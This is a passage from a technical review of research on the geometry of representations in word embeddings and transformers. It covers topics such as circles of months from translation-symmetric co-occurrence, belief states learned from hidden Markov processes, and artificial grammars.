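Suppose that how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends only on the interval between them. January and March then have the same ratio as August and October, and December is as close to January as January is to February. If $R(m)$ is the ratio for two months that are $m$ months apart, then

$$P_{ij}=P_iP_j\,R(m_{ij}),\qquad M^\star_{ij}=\frac{2\,\big(R(m_{ij})-1\big)}{R(m_{ij})+1}=C(m_{ij})$$

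This is called translation symmetry, because moving both months along the calendar by the same amount doesn't change the entry. The raw counts can still differ, since some months appear more often than others.

In the 12 by 12 table of these entries, each row is the row above it shifted by one place, with the last entry moving to the front. A matrix of this kind is circulant, and its eigenvectors are waves, whatever the function $C$ is. To see this, take a wave that completes $n$ cycles a year, $v_j=e^{2\pi\mathrm{i}nj/12}$, and multiply it by the matrix:

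$$\sum_{m=0}^{11}C(m)\,v_{j+m}=\Big(\sum_{m=0}^{11}C(m)\,e^{2\pi\mathrm{i}nm/12}\Big)v_j$$

Shifting a wave by $m$ months multiplies it by a constant, so the result is the same wave times the number in brackets, which is the eigenvalue $\lambda_n$. The cosine and sine with $n$ cycles have the same eigenvalue because $C$ is the same forwards and backwards in time.

Each coordinate of a word vector is an eigenvector entry times the square root of the eigenvalue. After subtracting the mean of the twelve vectors, month $j$ therefore has the vector

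$$\frac1{\sqrt6}\Big(\sqrt{\lambda_1}\cos\tfrac{2\pi j}{12},\ \sqrt{\lambda_1}\sin\tfrac{2\pi j}{12},\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\cos\tfrac{4\pi j}{12},\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\sin\tfrac{4\pi j}{12},\ \dots\Big)$$

The first two coordinates place the months on a circle in calendar order, and the others add faster oscillations, called harmonics. The derivation assumes that the vectors have enough dimensions to reproduce $M^\star$ exactly and that $M^\star$ has no negative eigenvalues.

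The sizes of the harmonics depend on $C$. In Wikipedia, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues found that it falls roughly exponentially with the interval. They add up the contributions of successive years, because a mention of January near April may refer to the January before or the one after:

$$C(m)=\sum_{k}q^{|m+12k|},\qquad\lambda_n=\frac{1-q^2}{1-2q\cos(\pi n/6)+q^2}$$

where $k$ runs over all whole numbers and $q$, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the association fades. For a very large number of evenly spaced words, the square roots of the eigenvalues approach

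$$a_n=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k_n^2}},\qquad k_n=\pi n$$

up to a common factor. Here the whole cycle has length 2, and $\sigma$ is the distance over which the association falls by a factor of $e$.

If $q=0.7$, an illustrative value and not the fitted one, January and February occur together 2.15 times as often as expected by chance, and January and July 1.27 times as often.

| Cycles per year | Eigenvalue | Radius of the circle | Share of variance |
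|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.84 | 0.553 | 55% |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.328 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.239 | 10% |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.197 | 7% |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.177 | 6% |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.121 (two points, not a circle) | 3% |

A plot of the first two principal components shows a circle with neighbouring months 30 degrees apart. In the next two components, neighbours are 60 degrees apart, so January coincides with July. A three-dimensional plot adds one of these components, such as $\cos2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the month's angle on the circle. Since $\cos2\theta=\cos^2\theta-\sin^2\theta$, the circle bends up at two opposite sides and down at the other two, which gives the saddle shape that researchers had seen in plots of language models' representations.

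### Years

Historical years do not wrap around. The year 1700 has no earlier neighbours in the list and 2020 has no later ones, so the matrix is no longer circulant and the waves above are not its eigenvectors. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues could still solve this case for the exponential $C(\Delta)=e^{-|\Delta|/\sigma}$, in the limit of many years on a scale from $-1$ to 1. They used the identity

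$$\Big(1-\sigma^2\frac{d^2}{dx^2}\Big)e^{-|x|/\sigma}=2\sigma\,\delta(x)$$

where $\delta$ is an infinitely narrow spike at zero. It turns the eigenvalue problem into the equation of a vibrating string, $\phi''=-k^2\phi$, plus a constant that comes from subtracting the mean. The solutions are again sines and cosines, but the conditions at the two ends determine which values of $k$ are possible:

$$\tan k=-\sigma k\ \text{ (sines)},\qquad\tan k=\frac{k}{1+\sigma(1+\sigma)k^2}\ \text{ (cosines)}$$

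The formula for $a_n$ is the same as before, with these values of $k$ in place of $\pi n$.

For example, suppose the association between years falls by a factor of $e$ every 80 years. For the 320 years from 1700 to 2020, this means $\sigma=0.5$, and the first two values of $k$ are 2.29 and 3.47. Over the whole period, the first component completes 0.73 cycles and the second completes 1.11. Because neither number is whole, the years form a loop whose ends don't meet.

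### Reading coordinates with a linear probe

A linear probe predicts a number, such as a year or a latitude, as a weighted sum of a representation's coordinates. It may seem odd that this works when the coordinates oscillate, but a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues proved a bound on the error for evenly spaced words in $D$ dimensions with wrap-around, provided that slower waves have larger eigenvalues. With the first $r$ principal components, the best probe leaves at most the following fraction of the variance unexplained, in the limit of many words:

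$$\varepsilon^2(r)\le\frac6{\pi^2}\left(\Big(\frac r{V_D}\Big)^{1/D}-\frac{\sqrt D}2\right)^{-1}$$

where $V_D$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1, which is 2 in one dimension. With ten components, the bound in one dimension is 13.5%. The error itself is 11%, because the five slowest sine waves account for 89% of the variance of a straight line. With 100 components the error is about 1.2%. In two dimensions, as on a map, halving the error takes about four times as many components.

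They tested the rate on word embeddings for the years from 1900 to 2020. In each of 100 trials, they fitted a probe to 60 years chosen at random and tested it on the rest. The error on the fitted years fell at about the predicted rate. With 60 components, the probe had as many weights as examples, so this error vanished, and the error on the other years rose to a peak. The probes generalized better when the fit penalized large weights. The bound applies only to the fitted years.

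### Tests on Wikipedia and in Gemma

The counts came from 3.37 million Wikipedia articles totaling 2.72 billion words, with a vocabulary of 25,000. The counts for months fit the exponential closely, except for a month's association with itself. This exception should not matter much, since adding the same amount to every diagonal entry adds that amount to every eigenvalue and does not change the eigenvectors. The counts for years also fit if a constant is added, and subtracting the mean removes that constant.

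The predictions use a decay length fitted to these counts, not to the word vectors. The months formed the expected circle and the years the expected open loop. When Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues counted dates such as "January 1" as single words, the 365 dates also traced the predicted curves. The theory correctly predicted the relative sizes and frequencies of the waves, but usually not their absolute size. The researchers attribute this error to the many negative eigenvalues of $M^\star$, which the simple theory omits.

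The symmetry is not perfect. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about events in those years.

These word vectors came from calculating the eigenvectors of the full matrix directly, not from running word2vec. The comparison therefore shows that the symmetry and the exponential describe the counts well enough to predict the vectors. The separate claim that training produces such vectors rests on the earlier comparison with word2vec by Karkada and colleagues (2025).

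For US states, the theory gives only a qualitative prediction, since the states are not evenly spaced. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues assumed an association that falls exponentially with the distance between the centres of the 48 contiguous states, chose the decay length by eye, and calculated the eigenvectors numerically. The leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the map. The researchers found similar patterns in word embeddings, in EmbeddingGemma (a model with 308 million parameters that turns texts into vectors) and in Gemma 2 2B, a language model with two billion parameters. In Gemma 2 2B, the strongest component mostly separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the others, so they had to leave it out.

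Gemma 2 2B is also the only language model in which they tested the months and years. They gave it prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and "In the year 1776" and recorded the activations at the last token. The months formed a circle, and the years formed a curve much like the predicted one. The model processes years digit by digit, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 had more similar representations than the theory suggests. This is good evidence about one small model from 2024. The claim that the predictions carry over to "a diverse set of larger sequence models" needs support from more than two models in the Gemma family.

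### Removing the month pairs

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues tested whether the circle depends on how often months occur with each other. They replaced every month–month count with the value expected by chance, which sets the month–month entries of $M^\star$ to zero. When they then calculated vectors with 1,000 dimensions for the 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order. The dot products between months were even close to the removed entries, although vectors that reproduced the altered matrix exactly would have dot products of zero.

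Their explanation is that many other words are seasonal too. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. In their model, a hidden variable $t$, the time of year, changes the probability of each seasonal word:

$$P(i\mid t)=P_i\,\big(1+g(t-t_i)\big)$$

Here $t_i$ is the time of year at which word $i$ is most common, and $g$ is a function that peaks at zero and averages to zero over the year. If words occur independently once the time of year is given, averaging over $t$ gives

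$$P_{ij}=P_iP_j\big(1+K(t_i-t_j)\big),\qquad K(\Delta)=\frac1T\int_{-T/2}^{T/2}g(u)\,g(u+\Delta)\,du$$

where $T$ is the length of the year. The ratio to chance depends only on the interval between the two words' seasons. Translation symmetry is therefore a consequence of the hidden variable, and it applies to all seasonal words, not only to the months.

This makes the circle robust, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that 1,000 seasonal words are spread evenly over the year and that each matrix entry is 0.5 times the cosine of the angle between two words. The once-a-year wave then has an eigenvalue of 250. The months alone would give an eigenvalue of only 3, so removing the 144 entries for pairs of months changes the wave by about 1%. When the word vectors have fewer dimensions than there are words, they keep the strong waves and lose most of the weak corrections needed to reproduce the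 missing entries.

They checked this explanation by building vectors from a much smaller table. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to put the months in order without any month–month counts, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. As more seasonal words were added, the error fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of words. Adding randomly chosen words also reduced the error, but more slowly.

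Seasonality can coexist with the independent yes-or-no attributes that Korchinski and colleagues (2025) used to explain analogies. If seasonality and these attributes affect co-occurrence independently, their contributions to the logarithm of the ratio add, and each has its own eigenvectors. The circle then remains, and it is at right angles to the attribute directions.

The ablation changed a table of counts, not the text. Deleting every sentence that mentions two months would also remove some pairs of a month and a seasonal word. The researchers also did not train a language model on text without such sentences, so the experiment does not show whether the model's circle would survive.

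### What the proof does not cover

The proofs apply to word embeddings, whose loss depends only on pair counts. The same shapes have been observed in Gemma, but the proofs do not cover it. One plausible reason they appear there is that language models learn simple correlations between tokens before more complex ones, and may keep this early structure. But Prieto and colleagues, who also found a circle of months in their autoencoder, obtained a map of cities from a network whose inputs had no useful correlations. Finding a map or a circle therefore does not show that pair counts produced it.

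Pair counts can predict the average vector of an ambiguous word such as "May", but not how a model uses context to select one of its meanings. In the lower-cased Wikipedia text, the month and the verb in "it may rain" are the same word, so they share one vector. Its position is so distorted that Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues left the word out when they calculated the principal components of the months. Gemma 2 2B also placed "May" off the circle in every layer when the month was the whole prompt, but with the longer prompt "The month of the year is May", the distortion faded from layer to layer.

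### Binary concepts and next-token prediction

Before the work on months, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, started instead from next-token prediction, with a simple distribution in place of real text. They assumed that each token is a list of yes-or-no concepts, such as royal or male, and that no two tokens have the same list. A context fixes some of these concepts and leaves the rest open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender, so the next word can be "king" or "queen". The concepts may depend on each other, but only the ones fixed by the context affect the prediction.

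The probability of token $y$ is again proportional to $\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y))$, with $f(x)$ the context vector and $g(y)$ the token vector. For two tokens that differ only in gender,

$$\log\frac{\hat p(\text{king}\mid x)}{\hat p(\text{queen}\mid x)}=\big(g(\text{king})-g(\text{queen})\big)\cdot f(x)$$

Suppose the model has learned the same ratio for every such pair in every context that leaves gender open, as it should if the concepts are independent. The difference vectors then all have the same dot product with each of these context vectors, so they have the same projection onto the space that the context vectors span. "King" minus "queen" is therefore parallel to "man" minus "woman" within that space.

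The ratios usually vary when concepts depend on each other. For this case, Jiang and colleagues consider contexts that fix the concept. If a context allows only female words, the probability of "king" should be zero, which a softmax can only approach by lengthening its vectors. They proved that as gradient descent lengthens the vectors, it turns all difference vectors for the same concept in one direction. The proof covers a simplified loss for a single concept and assumes fixed context vectors. Extending it to trained context vectors requires all the vectors to start at right angles to each other, with the two context vectors equally long.

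Simulations with three to seven concepts and randomly generated dependencies closely matched the theory, with difference vectors for the same concept having an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97. In LLaMA-2, an open language model from 2023, difference vectors for the same concept were also more similar to each other than to those for other concepts. Vectors for different concepts were almost at right angles to each other.

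They then tested whether concepts have matching directions in context and token vectors, using translated sentences as contexts and 27 concepts for the tokens. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, the average difference between French and Spanish sentence vectors was most similar to the differences between the vectors of French and Spanish words and of other closely related words. The similarities were lower than in the simulations, which they attribute to the complexity of real language. The results support the prediction qualitatively, but real text violates the assumption that a token determines all its concepts, since "May" can be a month or a verb. Like the free-vector theory of Zhao and Thrampoulidis, the model also doesn't explain how a transformer computes a context's vector from its words.

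### Average attention, layer by layer

Adler and colleagues studied this computation directly by asking how much of it depends on averages over a corpus. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, measured how much attention each token type pays to each other type on average. A transformer layer contains several attention heads, which move information between tokens, followed by a feed-forward network (MLP) that processes each token separately. If $P^h_{st}$ is the average attention that head $h$ pays to type $t$ when it updates a token of type $s$, the predicted average representation $c_s$ changes in two steps:

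$$m_s=c_s+\sum_h\sum_tP^h_{st}\,v^h(c_t),\qquad c_s^{\text{next}}=m_s+\mathrm{MLP}(m_s)$$

Here $v^h(c_t)$ is the information the head reads from the average token of type $t$, and the formula leaves out some normalization. The calculation starts from the model's input embeddings and repeats these steps through all layers without using any text again. It assumes that the attention a token receives is uncorrelated with the information read from it. It also applies the MLP once to the average input instead of averaging the MLP's outputs, and this approximation caused most of the error in each layer.

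They tracked the 1,000 most frequent tokens, which make up about two thirds of the text, and compared the predictions with measured averages. As alternatives, they replaced the average attention with weights based on how often words occur within five positions of each other, used the same weights for every query token, or ran each token without context. The table gives the cosine similarity between prediction and measurement, averaged over layers.

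| Source of the attention weights | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2 2B | Qwen-3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention in the model | 0.907 | 0.830 | 0.816 |
| Word co-occurrence | 0.834 | 0.724 | 0.258 |
| Same average weights for every query token | 0.786 | 0.682 | 0.430 |
| None (token without context) | 0.797 | 0.686 | 0.521 |

In GPT-2, a token without any context already gives a similarity of 0.797. Average attention raises this by 0.110 and co-occurrence by 0.037, about a third as much. In Gemma, the increase from co-occurrence is about a quarter of that from average attention. Adler and colleagues nevertheless conclude that co-occurrence can reproduce much of the effect of average attention in both models. They attribute the large errors of the co-occurrence version in Qwen to a numerical instability in the first layer, so that result provides little evidence about co-occurrence itself.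 Predictions over many layers were also less accurate in two Llama models, although the predictions for attention alone were as good as in the other models.

$M^\star$ is a property of the text, but measuring the average attention requires running a trained model. The prediction also uses the model's trained weights, so it describes the model's average behaviour compactly but doesn't derive this behaviour from the data.

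Adler and colleagues used a related average to study training. They took the average attention between the token types present in a context, rescaled it to sum to one, and combined it with each type's average information. The result ignores token order. They replaced attention with it for the 1,000 most frequent types in three Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. For about the first 100 training steps, this replacement hardly changed the loss, even though training had lowered the loss by more than three nats by then. Attention was still almost as evenly spread as in an untrained model, so the models were learning mainly through their other weights.

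The gap began to grow around step 128 and rose sharply up to step 2,000. The rise came at about the same step in all three models, in the period when heads that continue repeated sequences usually form. By the end of training, the largest model had the lowest loss, but with average attention the three models had quite similar losses. The larger models' advantage therefore came from computations that depend on the particular context, which corpus averages do not capture.

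## Training on hidden Markov processes whose exact predictions are known

For real text, nobody knows the correct probabilities of the next token in a given context. Some researchers therefore train transformers on sequences from a random process whose rules they have chosen. They can then calculate these probabilities, and from them the minimum loss, which is the conditional entropy of the process. They can also work out what a network would have to keep track of to reach this minimum, and look for it in the trained network.

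### A new Markov chain for every sequence

In the simplest kind of Markov chain, the next token depends only on the current one, so a table of transition probabilities describes the whole process. A model trained on a single chain could memorize the table. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, instead drew a new table at random for every sequence, so the model had to estimate it from the tokens so far. If all tables are equally likely, the best estimate of the probability that token $j$ follows token $i$ is

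$$\frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k}$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the number of times $j$ has followed $i$ so far, $N_i$ is the number of times any token has followed $i$, and $k$ is the number of different tokens (mostly two or three in their experiments). After "a b a a b a", for example, "b" has followed "a" twice and "a" has followed "a" once, so the next token is "b" with probability 3/5. A model that counted only single tokens would favour "a", which makes up four of the six.

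Small transformers with two attention layers learned to predict in nearly this way. In the first layer, each position attends to the token before it. In the second, the last position attends to all tokens that directly followed an earlier copy of the current token, and averages them. Edelman and colleagues call this circuit a statistical induction head, after the induction heads that continue repeated sequences in language models.

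The models reached this solution in stages. They first gave every token the same probability, then used the frequencies of single tokens, and then switched abruptly to the frequencies of pairs. The formula for the best prediction does not describe these stages. When Edelman and colleagues changed the training sequences so that single-token frequencies were no longer useful, the models learned the best solution faster, even when tested on the original kind of sequence. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that the experiment assumes an unlimited supply of new chains.

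### Hidden states and beliefs

A hidden Markov model moves between states that an observer cannot see, and each state emits tokens with its own probabilities. The tokens are evidence about the current state, and the belief state is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens seen so far.

Suppose there are two states and two tokens, A and B. State 1 emits A with probability 0.8, and state 2 emits A with probability 0.2. After each token, the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches to the other one. At the start, both states are equally likely. If the first token is A, the probability that state 1 emitted it is

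$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2}=0.8$$

The process may then switch states, so the probability that state 1 emits the next token is $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.74$. The next token is A with probability $0.74\times0.8+0.26\times0.2=0.644$. If it is A, the probability that state 1 emitted it is $0.592/0.644=0.919$.

For any hidden Markov model, a single formula covers both steps. Let $T^{(x)}$ be the matrix whose entry $ij$ is the probability that a process in state $i$ emits token $x$ and moves to state $j$. If the row vector $\eta$ is the current belief, the belief after seeing $x$ is

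$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, so the denominator is the probability of $x$.

| Tokens seen | Probability of state 1 for the next token | Probability that the next token is A | Minimum loss on the next token (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| A | 0.74 | 0.644 | 0.651 |
| A, A | 0.835 | 0.701 | 0.610 |
| A, B | 0.433 | 0.460 | 0.690 |

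Contexts that start with B have the same losses by symmetry. The minimum loss is therefore 0.693 nats on the first token, 0.651 on the second and, on average, 0.638 on the third. The number of contexts doubles with every token, but a single value summarizes each one. This value depends on the whole context, so unlike a Markov chain, the process has no fixed limit to its memory.

The calculation gives only the lowest possible loss, whereas an exact loss expression would give the loss for every setting of the weights. Researchers who use hidden Markov models mostly don't use such an expression and instead reason from the information needed for the best possible predictions.

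### Beliefs inside a small transformer

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained transformers with four layers and 64 dimensions on two hidden Markov models. The first, Mess3, has three states and three tokens. Each state persists with probability 0.9 and emits its most likely token with probability 0.85. A belief consists of three probabilities that add to one, so it is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Starting from equal probabilities, the update formula reaches only some of the points in the triangle, and these form a fractal.

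To find out whether the transformer contained this fractal, Shai and colleagues recorded its residual stream, the vector for each token that every layer reads and adds its output to. They used linear regression to find the matrix $W$ and vector $c$ for which $Wa+c$ came closest to the correct belief, where $a$ is the residual stream. In the last layer, the mean squared error was 0.0004, so the probabilities were typically off by about 0.02 or less. When $W$ and $c$ were fitted to only 20% of the data, they worked about equally well on the rest. When they randomly shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the fitted points collapsed onto the centre of the triangle, so the regression could not have produced the fractal from arbitrary activations.

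For Mess3, as for the two-state example, one can calculate the belief from the next-token probabilities, so the transformer might represent only its predictions. In the second process, RRXOR, different beliefs can give the same next-token probabilities. RRXOR repeats the rule used in the earlier two-word corpus whose pair counts all matched chance: after two random bits, the third is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but a model must still keep track of the first bit to predict the third.

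RRXOR has five hidden states, and an observer of its output can hold 36 distinct beliefs about which state it is in. In the trained transformer, the distances between the representations of these beliefs matched the distances between the beliefs themselves with an $R^2$ of 0.95, and matched the distances between next-token predictions with an $R^2$ of 0.31. Shai and colleagues found this representation only when they combined the activations of all layers.

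### What the best prediction does not determine

Shai and colleagues give a good reason to expect belief states. Two contexts that produce different belief states may lead to different predictions later, even if the next token has the same probabilities after both. To predict as well as possible, a recurrent network has to carry this difference forward in its state. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens instead, so Shai and colleagues treat the claim that its layers must contain the whole belief state as a hypothesis.

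The claim that this representation is linear has even less theoretical support. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer for RRXOR with hand-chosen weights that achieves the lowest possible loss but does not represent the belief geometry linearly. A theory based on the minimum loss alone therefore cannot rule out such a network. Linearity is an empirical finding about what gradient descent tends to produce.

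The architecture narrows down the possibilities. Each belief update requires the previous belief, but an attention layer processes all earlier tokens in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, therefore derived what a layer can compute if each token contributes its own correction, independently of the others:

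$$\pi+\sum_{s=1}^{d}\big(\Pr(S_d\mid z_s)-\pi\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the belief before any token, and $\Pr(S_d\mid z_s)$ is the belief at position $d$ given only the token at position $s$.

In the two-state example, the latest A adds 0.24 to the probability of state 1, the A before it adds 0.192, and the one before that adds 0.154. Starting from 0.5, the sum after two As is 0.932, although the correct belief is 0.835. After three it is 1.086, which is too large to be a probability. Later parts of the network have to correct this. In one-layer transformers trained on Mess3, Piotrowski and colleagues found that the attention step produced a fractal that differed from the fractal of correct beliefs and closely followed their theory. The feed-forward network then turned it into the correct one. They also confirmed their prediction that attention would fall by a constant factor with each step back.

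Such small networks may be described just as well as linear predictors. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head on a hidden Markov model with three states. The transformer attended mainly to a few recent tokens, and its output weights nearly matched those of the best linear predictor from the last eight tokens. A sum of separate corrections for each token is also a linear predictor, so the two studies may describe much the same computation.

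### Several hidden processes at once

Tracking beliefs about $n$ hidden states generally takes $n-1$ dimensions. Shai and colleagues expected that natural language, or even a realistic board game, would require more dimensions than the residual stream has. In a follow-up, *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues studied data from several processes running in parallel. They combined three versions of Mess3 with two other processes and assigned one token to each of the 432 combinations of outputs, so that nothing in a token revealed its five parts.

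Each of the five parts has three states, so a belief about one part has two dimensions. A model could track the five beliefs separately, in $5\times2=10$ dimensions, or track a single belief about all combinations of states, in $3^5-1=242$. If the parts are independent given the tokens seen, the belief about the combination is the product of the separate beliefs. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues proved that it remains a product after every update, so a model loses no information by storing only the separate beliefs.

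Their transformers did this. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations, whereas tracking all combinations would have required 135. Models with 480 dimensions gave a similar result, even though they had room for all the combinations. The directions for different parts were also approximately at right angles. In these processes, however, the probabilities of each part's next output determine the belief about that part, so this experiment, unlike the one with RRXOR, cannot distinguish beliefs from predictions.

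They then replaced some of the tokens with random ones. Because an observer can't tell which tokens are random, the beliefs about the five parts depend on each other, and storing them separately loses information. The models still collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They expanded only later, and expanded more at higher noise levels. The minimum loss explains why they eventually expanded but not why they started with so few dimensions.

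*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) proves a similar result for two agents that react to each other, again with artificial data.

### Artificial sequences in the prompts of language models

Large language models can predict sequences from hidden Markov models that they were not trained on. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025) prompted language models with long sequences from these processes and found that prediction accuracy approached the theoretical optimum.

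Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for belief states in six open models of the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, the largest with nine billion parameters. The prompts were sequences of 20,000 letters, written in the form "F Q V F", generated by 40 hidden Markov models. Predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters, then levelled off. A linear probe recovered the belief states from the later positions with an $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99 in the best layer.

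High values of $R^2$ are weak evidence on their own, because activations from sequences with almost no memory also gave surprisingly high values for most of the processes. Two of the four families of hidden Markov models provide better evidence, because their activations predicted the beliefs more accurately than the exact next-token probabilities did. Balcells and colleagues also replaced the activations at the last ten positions with those for a different belief. The models' predictions shifted towards those implied by the new belief, whereas inserting a random belief had no such effect. They acknowledge that this shift could come entirely from the part of the belief that determines the next token. They had also selected processes that the models predicted well.

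Even if a probe can recover a belief, the model may not use it. Dai and colleagues (2026) compared 12 language models with several standard algorithms on 75 hidden Markov models. No algorithm matched the language models' predictions in all cases, and some information in the models' early layers had no effect on later ones. The representation of a belief also need not be linear. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues had Llama-3.2 infer a normal distribution from numbers in its prompt. The activations that represented its beliefs about the distribution lay on curved surfaces, and moving them in a straight line took them off these surfaces.

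### Looking for hidden states in text

None of these prompts was natural text. The same test on natural text would require a list of the hidden states of language, with the probabilities of moving between them and of emitting each token, and nobody has such a list.

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, avoided this problem by adding a known hidden state to otherwise ordinary text. Gemma 2 2B wrote the text while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight unrelated directions, arranged in a ring. At each token, the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise changed to one of its two neighbours. Because Gemma's probabilities under each direction were available, Jerpelea could calculate the correct belief about the active direction at every token.

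A transformer with 110 million parameters, trained from scratch on this text, represented these beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.49. A second transformer, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached 0.41 on the same documents, so most of the result doesn't depend on having learned the ring. But the gap between the two disappeared in the part of each document before the first change of direction, where having learned the ring doesn't help, so the gap probably reflects what the first transformer learned about the transition rule. The average activations for the eight directions also formed a ring in the correct order, although the ring accounted for only 38% of their variance.

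*Stories in Space* (2026) defines beliefs over six emotions as a story unfolds. The researchers assumed this list of emotions rather than deriving it from the distribution of text.

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for belief states in Gemma 2 9B without specifying the hidden states in advance. He grouped features from a sparse autoencoder and selected 13 groups whose activity on web text formed a triangle or tetrahedron. If a position in such a shape represents a belief, it should predict the next token better than any single feature in the group. Five of the 13 groups passed this test on at least one of two kinds of sample. One of the five seemed to distinguish grammatical first, second and third person, and adding its directions to the model's activations changed the generated text in roughly the expected way.

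According to the main results, none of three randomly assembled groups passed, although a caption mentions one that did. Even without that exception, three controls are too few to show that real groups pass more often. If real and random groups were equally likely to pass, all five that passed would be among the 13 real groups about 29% of the time. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary because there are no known hidden states to compare the groups with.

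### Reasons to expect the approach to scale

Shai and colleagues argue that hidden Markov models are less restrictive than they seem, since one with enough states can represent any distribution of token sequences. This is true, but the number of states may be infinite. For example, generating parentheses correctly nested to any depth takes infinitely many states, whereas a hierarchical grammar can describe the nesting with a few rules. Different hidden Markov models can also generate the same sequences. Shai and colleagues argue that every process has a standard minimal description based on its possible futures, and that transformers should learn this description. However, constructing it for text would require knowing the distribution of text, which is unknown.

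A large corpus also comes from many sources, not from one stationary process. *The geometry of nonergodic composition*, by Ray, Riechers and Shai, extends the theory to such mixtures, in which a model has to infer the source as well as its hidden state. Simplex (2025), the research organisation where all three work, argues in a progress report that this inference gives rise to in-context learning and makes the loss fall as a power of the context length. The argument resembles the idea that the uncertainty of real text declines slowly because a longer context reveals more about the text's subject, but it doesn't identify the sources in a real corpus.

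The residual stream of the nine-billion-parameter Qwen model has 4,096 dimensions. If each factor has three states, this is enough to track the combinations of only seven factors, but enough to represent separate beliefs about 2,048. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues expect frontier models to be under extreme pressure to separate the factors, because otherwise they could represent very little of their training data. If models do separate them, researchers might be able to study each factor without first understanding the whole model. Shai and colleagues knew the factors in their artificial data in advance, but they say researchers will need new tools to find the factors in a language model.

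## Training on artificial grammars with known rules

A grammar can describe nested phrases with a few rules, because the rules can be applied again to their own results. Independent features and hidden Markov models don't describe such phrases well. Some theorists therefore train networks on text generated by artificial grammars. They can calculate the correct probability of every next token, as with hidden Markov models, and can also study how much text a network needs to discover each level of structure.

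A context-free grammar consists of visible symbols (the tokens), hidden symbols, and rules that replace a hidden symbol with a sequence of symbols, such as "noun phrase → article, noun". "Context-free" means that the rules for a symbol do not depend on its neighbours. Generation starts from a single hidden symbol and applies rules until only tokens remain, which produces a tree with the tokens as its leaves. Assigning a probability to each rule gives a probability distribution over strings.

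This distribution is not tractable in general. Grammars with random rules can also produce text with little structure. In the Random Language Model, a family of grammars with random rule weights, the output changes from gibberish to structured text as a "temperature" parameter varies, according to *Phase structure of the Random Language Model* (2026).

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced a more restricted family, the random hierarchy model. Each level of the tree has its own vocabulary of $v$ symbols. Each hidden symbol has $m$ equally likely rules, and each rule produces $s$ symbols of the next level down. With $L$ levels of rules, every string has $d=s^L$ tokens and every tree has the same shape. The rules are random, except that two different hidden symbols can never produce the same sequence. The rules use $vm$ of the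 $v^s$ possible sequences, a fraction $f=m/v^{s-1}$, so $m$ can be at most $v^{s-1}$.

### A grammar with 24 strings

Take $v=3$, $m=2$, $s=2$ and $L=2$, with these rules:

| Level | Rules |
|---|---|
| Top | P → XY or ZZ; Q → YZ or XX; R → ZX or YY |
| Bottom | X → ab or ba; Y → bc or cb; Z → ac or ca |

To generate a string, pick a top symbol at random, such as Q, and then one of its rules, such as YZ. If Y becomes "cb" and Z becomes "ac", the string is "cbac". There are 3 top symbols with 2 rules each, and 2 rules for each of the two symbols below, which makes $3\times2\times2^2=24$ strings out of the 81 possible strings of four letters. The general formula is

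$$v\,m^{1+s+\dots+s^{L-1}}=v\,m^{(d-1)/(s-1)}$$

If a model has to predict the last token without any context, all three tokens are equally likely, so the lowest possible loss is $\log3\approx1.099$ nats. The token just before it rules out one possibility, because no pair repeats a letter, and the loss falls to $\log2\approx0.693$. The first two tokens can narrow the choice further. In "cba?", the pair "cb" must come from Y, which can only be followed by Y or Z. A pair that starts with "a" comes from X or Z, so this one must come from Z and the last token must be "c". Half of all contexts determine the last token in this way, so the lowest average loss is 0.347.

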